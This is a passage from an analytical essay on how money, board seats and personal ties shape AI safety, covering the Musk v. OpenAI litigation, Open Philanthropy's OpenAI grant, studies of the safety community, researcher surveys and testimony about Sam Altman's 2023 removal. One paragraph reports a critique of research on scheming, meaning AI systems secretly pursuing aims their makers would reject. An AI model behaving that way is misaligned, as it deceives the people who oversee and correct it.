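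In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman and then took him back, with Microsoft and other investors playing a part in his return. Microsoft gained a more direct link to OpenAI that month through a nonvoting observer seat on the board, held by Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice president. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024. A spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI and promised regular meetings with stakeholders to strengthen work on safety and security. Microsoft may therefore have kept much of the access the seat had provided.

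Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft and others, and he and his company xAI asked for an order forbidding such links. The two competition agencies then set out their view of the law in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), without taking a position on what had actually happened. They made two main points:

- An observer may count as a director in some circumstances. Otherwise, a company could get into a rival's meetings just by giving its representative a different title.
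- Resigning does not necessarily end the matter. The company might create another such link, and it may still hold sensitive information that it got through the first one.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny's Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025), the statement was a sign that companies should expect closer attention to their boards. The point about information also applies to any study of networks. If a director learns how a rival tests for dangerous abilities and then resigns, a researcher who counts only current board seats will record no connection, even though the director still has that knowledge.

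The lawsuit did not settle whether the links were legal. In the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim about shared directors because Hoffman and Templeton had both left before Musk's side made it. The agencies had cited older cases that courts allowed to continue even though the director had resigned, in one case before the complaint was filed. The judge held that later Supreme Court decisions required Musk's side to show a present or threatened injury when it first made the claim, and by then the last link had been over for four months. Musk's side argued that the links might resume, citing interviews in which Hoffman seemed unhappy about having left OpenAI's board, but she did not think that was enough.

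The Section 8 ban covers only competitors, so it does not stop a foundation executive from joining the board of a company the foundation funds. It also does not cover friends at rival companies who share information informally. Section 8 rests on nearly the opposite view of ties from Coleman's. He thought that people who share information can punish broken promises, while Section 8 rests on the assumption that competitors who share it may harm everyone else. Both views could be right about the same director, who might warn a company about a dangerous flaw and also discuss prices with it.

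### When the developer has the upper hand

An AI company sometimes has more power than its investors. In the same lawsuit, xAI claimed that OpenAI had ordered investors in its October 2024 funding round not to put money into competitors. Altman denied this in a court declaration. He said that certain investors were due ongoing access to OpenAI's confidential information, and that OpenAI had told them they would lose this access if they made "non-passive investments" in its competitors.

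The judge found very little evidence for xAI's version. xAI had submitted three news articles but no declaration from an investor to confirm it. xAI had also raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors, so any order to stay away had not deterred every investor.

Even Altman's version describes a form of network power, because OpenAI could attach conditions to information that investors wanted. An investor in two rival developers would be a natural broker, in Burt's sense, and OpenAI's condition made that position harder to keep. The condition had a plausible business reason, since an investor could pass OpenAI's plans to a competitor. But the same investor might also have shared news that a competitor had found and fixed a serious flaw.

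The judge also refused to infer a conspiracy from Microsoft's heavy investment in OpenAI. She wrote that a close business relationship could not by itself make one company responsible for the other's behaviour. Researchers who study safety should be at least as strict. Microsoft's stake is a good reason to look for its influence on a particular decision, but the stake alone does not show that Microsoft influenced it.

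### Two donors to OpenAI

Before cloud companies began funding it, OpenAI depended on donations. Musk gave more than $44 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his donations in the organisation's first years at $38 million. In September 2017, when Musk suspected that his colleagues wanted to make a profit, he told them he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

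This seems to fit Emerson's account of power. Musk had something OpenAI needed, he threatened to withhold it, and he got a reassuring answer. Such power can fade quickly. Musk left the board in February 2018, Microsoft invested the following year, and OpenAI no longer needed his money. However, Altman may have meant what he wrote at the time, and OpenAI's lawyers produced evidence that Musk had considered turning the organisation into a business himself.

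Musk had no contract that set conditions on his gifts. In March 2025 the judge thought it was a toss-up whether his emails with the other founders had created a binding charitable trust. The case went to trial in 2026, and in May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him. His $44 million in gifts gave him no lasting say in OpenAI's decisions.

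Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, asked for more in return for a smaller sum. Its 2017 grant paid OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, received a seat on OpenAI's board. He and one other director were to oversee the organisation's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and that Open Philanthropy replied by proposing a partnership, which it expected to bring more benefit than the money itself.

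Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He expected to argue for more research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and for careful study of future policy problems. He also wanted OpenAI to concentrate on high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy said it hoped to act as a broker by introducing OpenAI to other groups worried about AI risk, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

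According to the grant page's disclosure, OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These relationships matter partly because Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations that best fitted its plans. At least two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy does not say on the page whether either of them advised on this grant, and it also spoke to other laboratories and safety groups. They may have been excellent advisers, since few people understood the field in 2017, but outsiders cannot tell how far any advice they gave reflected their expertise and how far it reflected their interest in the result.

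Open Philanthropy thought that existing friendships would help the two organisations talk openly. Granovetter would probably have agreed, because people believe those they know well. The same friendships could have made it awkward for Karnofsky to oppose OpenAI's managers, or to recommend against renewing a grant to his housemates' employer. OpenAI's staff reviewed the grant page before publication, which would make unflattering remarks less likely.

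### Did the grant change anything?

One of Open Philanthropy's questions for later review was whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". The grant page can't answer this because it records what people hoped for before the partnership began, but it does contain some clues about what to expect.

OpenAI probably depended only modestly on Open Philanthropy. The foundation noted that OpenAI had other significant sources of money and said it was comfortable with the share it was providing, but that this was less true of its other grantees in the field. Once Microsoft had invested, Open Philanthropy's $30 million was a tiny part of OpenAI's funding; Microsoft's eventual $13.75 billion was more than 450 times as much. If Emerson was right, the foundation had more power over small safety groups than over the developer it most wanted to influence. A research group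 that gets most of its income from one donor has a strong reason to study what the donor cares about, even if the donor never mentions it.

Selection is a serious rival explanation for any later agreement between the two. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it thought that some breakthroughs might need to stay secret for safety. By the time of the grant, OpenAI had published statements closer to that view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. So if OpenAI later kept a dangerous result to itself, the board seat would be a doubtful explanation, as it had been moving that way already. (Informal conversations before the grant might have moved it, which would be influence through friendship, with no help from the money.)

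DeepMind is a rough comparison. Open Philanthropy rated it as highly as OpenAI, but Google owned it and Karnofsky had no seat on its board. Researchers at the two companies published their joint paper on learning from human preferences in the same year as the grant, so DeepMind was doing safety research without such a partnership. If DeepMind then expanded that work as quickly as OpenAI did, Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board probably added little. Slower growth at DeepMind would suggest that the seat mattered more, though Google's ownership and the different people involved would still complicate the comparison.

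Minutes of OpenAI's board meetings from 2017 to 2020 would be better evidence. They might show Karnofsky proposing a safety budget that the managers had not planned, or objecting to a release and being overruled. But if he usually settled matters on his weekly visits, he would have had little to vote against at board meetings, and the minutes could miss his influence.

The personal ties also outlasted the partnership's original purpose. A chart of grants from 2017 would connect Karnofsky to OpenAI, but once the Amodeis had left to found Anthropic, his closest family ties were to OpenAI's rival. His marriage is probably a better guide than the grant to whose arguments he would find persuasive.

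### Paying to influence the rules

Money can also affect safety decisions through the people who write the rules. A foundation that fears an AI catastrophe can pay for experts to work in government offices. An investor who thinks safety rules will cripple the industry can pay for election campaigns. The same questions apply to both, though people may call one education and the other buying influence, depending on their view of the rules.

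Suppose an American senator is drafting a bill that would make developers submit their models to outside tests. A foundation pays the salary of an AI specialist in her office, and a group of technology investors puts $10 million into a political fund that runs advertisements against supporters of the bill. The grant may appear in public records, and the fund has to report its donors and spending if it is a political committee under federal election law.

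The grant would show that the specialist had regular access to the senator, but not that he changed her mind, because she may have already wanted the tests when she accepted him. If she needed his expertise and had no budget to hire anyone else, she also depended somewhat on the foundation. The foundation's interests would also be worth examining, since its donors might own shares in a developer that could easily afford the tests.

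The fund's filings would show who wanted the bill to fail and how much they were willing to spend. If the senator then dropped the bill, she might have feared the advertisements or found too few votes to pass it. It would help to know whether senators in safe seats, who had less to fear from a campaign, dropped their support at the same rate.

Spending totals could also mislead. The specialist has to rewrite a clause or explain a test to influence the bill, which usually leaves drafts and emails, while the fund can influence it just by existing. If the fund's first advertisements end one politician's career, twenty others may avoid the subject, and the fund will never need to spend money against them. Its filings would then show the least spending where its threat had worked best. To find that influence, a researcher would have to ask legislative staff which proposals they had abandoned and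 when they had first heard about the fund.

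## What interviews, field observation and surveys show

Social scientists have read the AI safety community's forums, interviewed its members and surveyed the wider AI profession to learn what people in the community believe, how they came to believe it, and whether AI researchers outside it agree. Joint papers, contracts and grants show who was in a position to influence whom, but they reveal much less about these beliefs.

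### Epistemic communities

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas tried to explain why governments sometimes agree on technical problems that few of their officials understand. When scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, were destroying the ozone layer, officials didn't know how bad the damage would be or what their countries should want. They turned to experts, who largely agreed with one another and formed what Haas called an epistemic community. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), by Haydn Belfield, quotes his definition, which requires recognised expertise and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge within that domain". Haas added that members share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and policy aims.

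A lobby can look much like an epistemic community from outside. Haas thought that an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if its beliefs about causes turned out to be wrong, whereas a lobby would look for new arguments. This test is hard to apply to people who fear an AI catastrophe, because the fact that one hasn't happened yet doesn't show that they are wrong.

Belfield listed conditions that help such a community persuade governments. Its members need respected data and access to the people in charge, and their aims should be compatible with what institutions already want. They also do better if they join the debate early, while the question still looks technical. In 2020 he thought AI researchers met these conditions and would probably continue to.

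In *Existential Risk*, a student thesis on the United States and China from 2015 to 2024, Kalish (2025) found that the AI safety movement had acquired many traits of an epistemic community but no lasting influence on policy in either country. Kalish blamed competition between the two powers. In the United States, early interest in safety regulation under President Biden gave way to pressure for deregulation. Both countries faced that competition, so comparing them can't show how the movement would have fared without it. But the comparison does suggest that access to officials has little effect once the advice conflicts with something they want more.

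### Four routes into the community

In "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one epistemic community. The groups shared an interest in effective altruism, existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) and longtermism (the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions).

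Ahmed and colleagues defined an epistemic community more loosely than Haas did. Under their definition, members must share values and ways of producing knowledge, but outsiders need not recognise them as experts. This difference matters a lot for AI safety because the early field lacked outside recognition.

The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds forums about the future of AI. She takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the forums in her spare time. Eventually she realises that the community behind her biggest decisions is also shaping what companies, journalists and governments think about AI. Ahmed and colleagues say that real people follow much the same path, and they studied four kinds of activity that keep it going:

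- Forums and career advice: on LessWrong, newcomers can get quick, detailed replies to their arguments. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, requires "significant trust" from existing members, which people can earn by posting good work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Advisers such as the website 80,000 Hours suggest careers.
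- Forecasting: members estimate when AI will reach particular abilities, which *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) called a common feature of safety research. A forecaster can earn a reputation without a degree by being right about short-term questions. Forecasts also affect recruitment, because someone who expects human-level AI in two years has little reason to start a six-year doctorate.
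- Research papers: some researchers publish on LessWrong first, so the people who decide whether their work matters are mostly other members.
- Prizes: a funder chooses a question and pays for good answers, and the winners gain money and attention. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI.

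Ahmed and colleagues argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a forum reader might win a prize competition, get hired by a safety organisation and then write posts that attract new readers.

This account of how the community sustains itself is plausible, but the method has limits. The study could easily miss students who read the same forums, found them unconvincing and went into another field. It therefore can't show how often the forums change people's minds and how often they attract people who were already worried. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so it is unclear which of these habits are specific to AI safety; physicists, for example, also have preprints and prizes. Members who work at AI companies have a chance to influence releases, but a study of forums and prizes can't show whether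 they did.

The paper appeared in a journal issue with a strong point of view. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's introduction argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. The paper's observations may still be accurate, but a sympathetic observer might have described the same forums as a place where unknown people with good ideas are listened to.

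The field has also changed since 2024. Applications to the MATS fellowship have grown about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and safety papers at the main conferences increasingly come from people with no confirmed link to the old organisations. Members disagree about the field's purpose. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, but notes that many people in the field define it by catastrophic risks from future systems. The field may have been closer to a single community with a single purpose in 2022 than it is in 2026.

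### How a funder decided whom to believe

The most useful interviews come from a study of effective altruism as a whole, *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025). It combines three separate research projects, on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat (grown from animal cells) and AI safety, and draws on 217 interviews, along with documents and, for cultured meat, years of direct observation. The AI safety project included 61 of the interviews, with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism (a movement that wants to transform the human condition through technology) in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London.

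Taillandier and colleagues write that effective altruism combines an egalitarian outlook with "strong symbolic and material hierarchies", meaning that some members have much more money than others and some people's opinions count for much more. They make this remark in their introduction and did not measure either hierarchy, but their interviews give it some support. Several people described tension between activists and an elite that included Holden Karnofsky and the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. A researcher at Open Philanthropy thought the leaders' growing interest in existential risk might seem out of touch to other members. But the study found that the movement also encourages donors on ordinary incomes to act as experts themselves, judging causes and questioning established authorities.

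In 2011 Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend a grant to what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded it in 2000 to hasten the arrival of advanced AI, but by 2011 it was working on the dangers instead. Karnofsky agreed with many of the institute's most controversial views, but he knew little about AI research himself, and few of the people he thought likely to know better had endorsed it.

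By 2016 he had changed his mind. Open Philanthropy had talked informally with researchers and investors who had publicly warned of catastrophic risks, and he had been impressed by Nick Bostrom's book and by an open letter. He now argued that no academic field specialized in the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought more about them than Bostrom or relevant staff at MIRI.

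Karnofsky at first held MIRI's lack of endorsements against it, but he gave this little weight once he concluded that there were no established experts to give them. Both judgements may have been right. However, Open Philanthropy had consulted people who were already worried about AI, and his conclusion led to funding for others who shared that worry. This fits the network power account fairly well, since a few people's judgement about whom to trust helped turn a fringe subject into one that researchers could make a living from.

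In the other two causes, effective altruists faced criticism from outside the movement. Tropical medicine had its own experts, and when outside reviewers found errors behind an estimate of deworming's benefits, the effective altruist charity Giving What We Can revised its figure. Scientists and entrepreneurs working on cultured meat complained openly that effective altruists were dogmatic and unqualified, though one scientist was glad of their money. AI safety lacked a similar outside check, as the movement was helping to create the experts who might have corrected it.

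### Insularity and its defence

One objection to the community's insularity is partly about hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that when he chose people for his new team, it was much easier to consider someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". That is a sensible way to save time, and it is what one would expect from Kollock's experiments on uncertainty. But if every team hires this way, strangers with useful ideas will struggle to join one.

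Critics also argue that insularity narrows the research. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, became very popular among safety researchers. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to the area ignored mainstream research and reinvented existing methods. If Hendrycks is right, a few leaders and funders set the agenda. But researchers may also have chosen the method because it seemed promising, and some of the work may well prove useful.

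One group of researchers has given a similar warning about research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its makers would reject. They compared it with attempts half a century ago to teach apes language, when scientists who badly wanted to see language in their animals tended to find it. They noted that a small, overlapping set of people had written most of the papers on scheming and belonged to a close community that already expected very powerful AI soon. They wanted better controls, but did not conclude that scheming is imaginary.

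David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected three reasons that researchers outside universities gave for avoiding academic publication: they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Another Transformer article describes a political downside as well, because the community raised the alarm before building a broad coalition to channel the public's fear and anger into political action.

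The argument for independence is that academics didn't want the work. Krueger says most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that he might spend more time on AI safety if he were a better person, but that he would lose his funding and be unable to support as many students. According to *AI Development for the Public Interest*, the field still had no conference of its own in 2021, though workshops on it had become regular events at larger AI conferences. Private donors and independent organisations could pay for research that a cautious department would have turned down.

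Independence also made researchers faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in frontier AI research. Peer review in computer science is also not always worth the wait, because some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews.

This is a good defence of starting outside academia, but a weaker one of staying there. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, says safety is now a very popular subject and that academia has no shortage of students. A young professor today risks much less by taking it up than the one who feared for his grants. Access to the best models is still a reason to work at a company or with one, but it isn't a reason to avoid outside criticism. (Transformer's own position is a little awkward, as the article discloses that Coefficient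 Giving is its main funder. It published the criticism anyway.)

The neighbouring field of AI ethics also has disputes over who counts as an expert. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) draws on interviews with 75 technologists, including researchers, open-source contributors, artists and activists. Some had gained legitimacy for their ethical claims by turning them into numbers or automated tools, while people who based their claims on lived experience struggled to be heard. Outsiders to AI safety face a similar barrier, though so do outsiders to many other fields.

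### Checking claims instead of trusting people

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, responds directly to Ahmed and colleagues, who noted that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles that would let outsiders check a claim without knowing the person who made it. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, report failures as well as successes, and disclose any access to models that others lack. For a major safety claim, they would have to commission at least one independent team to try to disprove it.

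Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations in some substance. Based on zero out of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent, and Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research.

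That conclusion is too strong for a pilot with ten papers and one judge. The measure is also unfair to new work, because other teams usually replicate a result after it appears, too late for the original paper to cite them. The fuller study that Navaie plans, with at least 30 papers and two judges, should also look for later papers that checked the original claims.

The code would still require trust. If Northgate, the imaginary developer from earlier examples, claims that its new model won't help anyone make a weapon, only people with access to the model can test the claim properly. Northgate would probably give that access to evaluators it already knows, who may have friends on its staff. Navaie suggests choosing some verifiers by lottery, which would help with this problem. A lottery would also make the process harder for Northgate, so a funder, a journal or a government would probably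 have to require it. Navaie admits that whoever adopts the code first takes on burdens that its competitors avoid.

### What AI researchers worry about

All these studies concern people who have thought about AI safety for years, but most AI researchers have not joined the AI safety community. The largest recent survey of the profession is *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). They collected 165,226 names from AI papers posted online since 2020 and invited 99,516 of these researchers, chosen at random, to take part in June and July 2024.

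The stated response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey. Of those invited, 5.3 per cent finished it, and the team at University College London analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent of the number invited. About 77 per cent of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The survey was available only in English, which may partly explain why just 8 per cent of those who gave a country worked in China.

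The respondents were optimistic about AI. About 87 per cent thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British public in an earlier survey. They were also fairly willing to accept blame, as two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the effects.

When asked what worried them most, 10.6 per cent named malicious use, 9.9 per cent misuse, 8.8 per cent misinformation and 7.1 per cent jobs. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, a finding that O'Donovan and colleagues call a "corrective" to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers.

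The low response rate probably doesn't explain such a small figure. For the true share to be 10 per cent, people who worried most about existential risk would have had to respond at less than a third of everyone else's rate. That seems unlikely, since people with strong fears about a subject usually want to talk about it.

More importantly, the team put worries about alignment and control, such as trusting AI with important decisions before anyone knows it shares our interests, in a separate category with 4.0 per cent of answers. Because one answer could go into several categories, the two together account for at most 7.4 per cent, about the same as jobs. Karanam, the main coder of the answers, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure doesn't tell the full story. She also reports that the share was much the same in universities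 and companies.

Answers about malicious use are ambiguous too. Someone who wrote that bad people would use AI to do terrible things might have meant anything from fake reviews to a new plague.

### Which institutions researchers trusted

Researchers may share the safety community's worries without trusting the companies where many of its members work. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed people who had published at two leading conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of the survey. Respondents rated how far they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

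The surveyed researchers placed the most trust in scientific associations and international research organisations, which scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Respondents in the United States gave their own military 0.73, less than half the 1.56 it received from the American public. Among companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored relatively well, while Facebook scored lowest of the American ones. The most trusted bodies controlled very little AI, which may partly explain why researchers trusted them.

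These scores are out of date. OpenAI had become a partly commercial company only six months before the survey, ChatGPT was three years away, and Anthropic did not exist. Newer surveys measure trust less directly. In the University College London survey, a majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts for a report published in 2025, and just over half had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Neither result gives a trust score for each developer, so it is impossible to say whether Anthropic's reputation for caution extends beyond its own circle.

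### Do the connected few speak for the profession?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky went further in a 2025 book, arguing that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone dies. Critics cite the 3 per cent figure as evidence that people with such views speak only for themselves.

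The figure can't support that much, because the statement and the survey concern different things. Someone can think extinction deserves serious attention and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely various disasters were. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise this survey because it pushed respondents to make predictions and because the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Those objections are fair, but their own question has the opposite bias, because asking only for the greatest worry hides respondents' other worries.

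| What researchers were asked | Survey year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Should AI safety, broadly defined, be a higher priority? (Zhang and colleagues) | 2019 | 68% said yes |
| How likely is extinction or something as bad? (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | 38–51% gave it at least a 10% chance |
| What one thing worries you most? (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 2024 | 3.4% named existential risk |
| How do AI's risks compare with its benefits? (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 2024 | 9% thought the risks were greater |

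These results suggest that many AI researchers take the danger seriously and want more safety work, but few rank extinction as their top concern. The small, well-connected group can therefore reasonably claim to speak for the profession when it asks for more safety research, but much less so when it says catastrophe should come before every other problem. The surveys do not support Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

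The profession's view may be wrong, since a specialist in medical imaging may have thought little about runaway AI, while a safety researcher at a frontier developer may have studied it for years. In the 2024 survey, researchers were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment, and less likely to worry about hype, if they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most tasks, was inevitable. So some of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. Models have improved a great deal in the more than two years since respondents answered, and their opinions may have changed.

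The survey also can't isolate the people who build the most capable models. People in industry or government together made up 23 per cent of respondents, and most of them probably worked on something else. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the researchers closest to the technology are the most uncertain about it. But a wide range of answers doesn't establish uncertainty, because respondents could each be confident about a different worry.

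### Measuring ties and beliefs together

Neither the 2019 survey nor the 2024 one recorded whom respondents had worked with, lived with or taken money from. O'Donovan and colleagues can compare universities with companies, but not a researcher who has ten friends at Anthropic with one who has none. The interview studies describe connected people in detail but have no comparable group of unconnected people.

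Both teams found their respondents through published papers, so a partial remedy would be fairly easy. With permission, they could match each person's answers to a map of co-authors, which would show whether people closer to the main safety organisations are more likely to put existential risk first. They almost certainly are, but that could be because worried people join safety organisations, because those organisations make people worried, or both.

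The MATS fellowship offers a way to separate the two. It rejects the great majority of its applicants, some of whom must have only just missed a place. A researcher could survey everyone on applying and again two years later, then compare those who barely got in with those who just missed out. The two groups should have started with similar abilities and fears, but only the fellows would have spent months among the field's established researchers. If the fellows' views moved towards their mentors' and the others' did not, the fellowship would be the most likely cause. The researcher could also usefully ask both groups which developers' safety promises they believed, because friendship seems most likely to affect judgement there.

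## What sworn testimony shows about OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday night he had negotiated his return, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. In those five days directors, executives, investors and staff all had to pick a side, and several later explained their choices under oath. Their testimony is evidence of how connected people behave when their loyalties conflict, which surveys can't show.

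The sworn testimony comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. Lawyers questioned the main participants in depositions, which are recorded interviews under oath, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026. Musk wasn't suing over the dismissal, but his lawyers raised it to argue that even Altman's own board hadn't trusted him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. They therefore had more reason to ask about his honesty than about safety.

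### The board's powers

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's board appointed the chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk as a paid expert. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he said that a nonprofit's directors serve its mission because it has no owners, and that they can properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing that mission. He was describing customary practice, not OpenAI's bylaws.

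The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Microsoft had invested billions in the business but had no board seat, and it gained a nonvoting observer only later. McCauley testified that she had believed the structure could resist pressure from investors, though it relied on managers to keep the board informed.

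Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors left during 2023, including Reid Hoffman. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, reports that Shivon Zilis was another. If those two had stayed, the four votes against Altman would not have been a majority, so the departures helped make the dismissal possible.

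### A memo that relied on one colleague

The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo in a form that would disappear because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

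Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. Sutskever had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). She was also his source for a claim that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't question other colleagues whom the memo named as witnesses. When a lawyer asked why not, he said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

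Granovetter would have expected this, since people prefer information from someone they know well. But the memo also relied on trust in place of checking, a weakness that Bashir and colleagues modelled. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The other directors had reasons for concern beyond the memo. Toner testified that they already had their own concerns, which Murati and Sutskever had strengthened. Murati had also spoken to the directors herself. But if they counted her conversations and Sutskever's memo as two separate warnings, they were to some extent counting Murati's account twice.

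### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field (2026) uses testimony and exhibits to reconstruct much of what followed.

The directors told Altman on Friday that they were removing him. He testified that he was completely shocked and warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos. They replied that it was too late to stop. Their public statement said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman, whom they had removed from the board, left the company with him. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had received no warning and thought a director should have called Microsoft first, according to Courthouse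 News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission, but he disagreed with her.

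The directors also discussed merging with Anthropic that weekend. Sutskever testified that Toner told the others of a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he didn't know which side had approached the other first. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and recalled Toner as the most supportive.

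OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about the ties behind this proposal. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, as had Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky. In October 2023 Toner had also published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. These ties may explain why the call happened so quickly, but they are weak evidence of a motive for dismissing Altman. The directors urgently needed people who could run OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders had worked there. The date of the first message about a merger would help show whether it was planned before 17 November or was an emergency response on the 18th.

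On Sunday the directors publicly stood by their decision in a statement that Murati refused to sign. They replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages. At about 2.30 a.m. he asked whether things were going well or badly, and she answered, "Directionally very bad". He offered to walk away if that would help.

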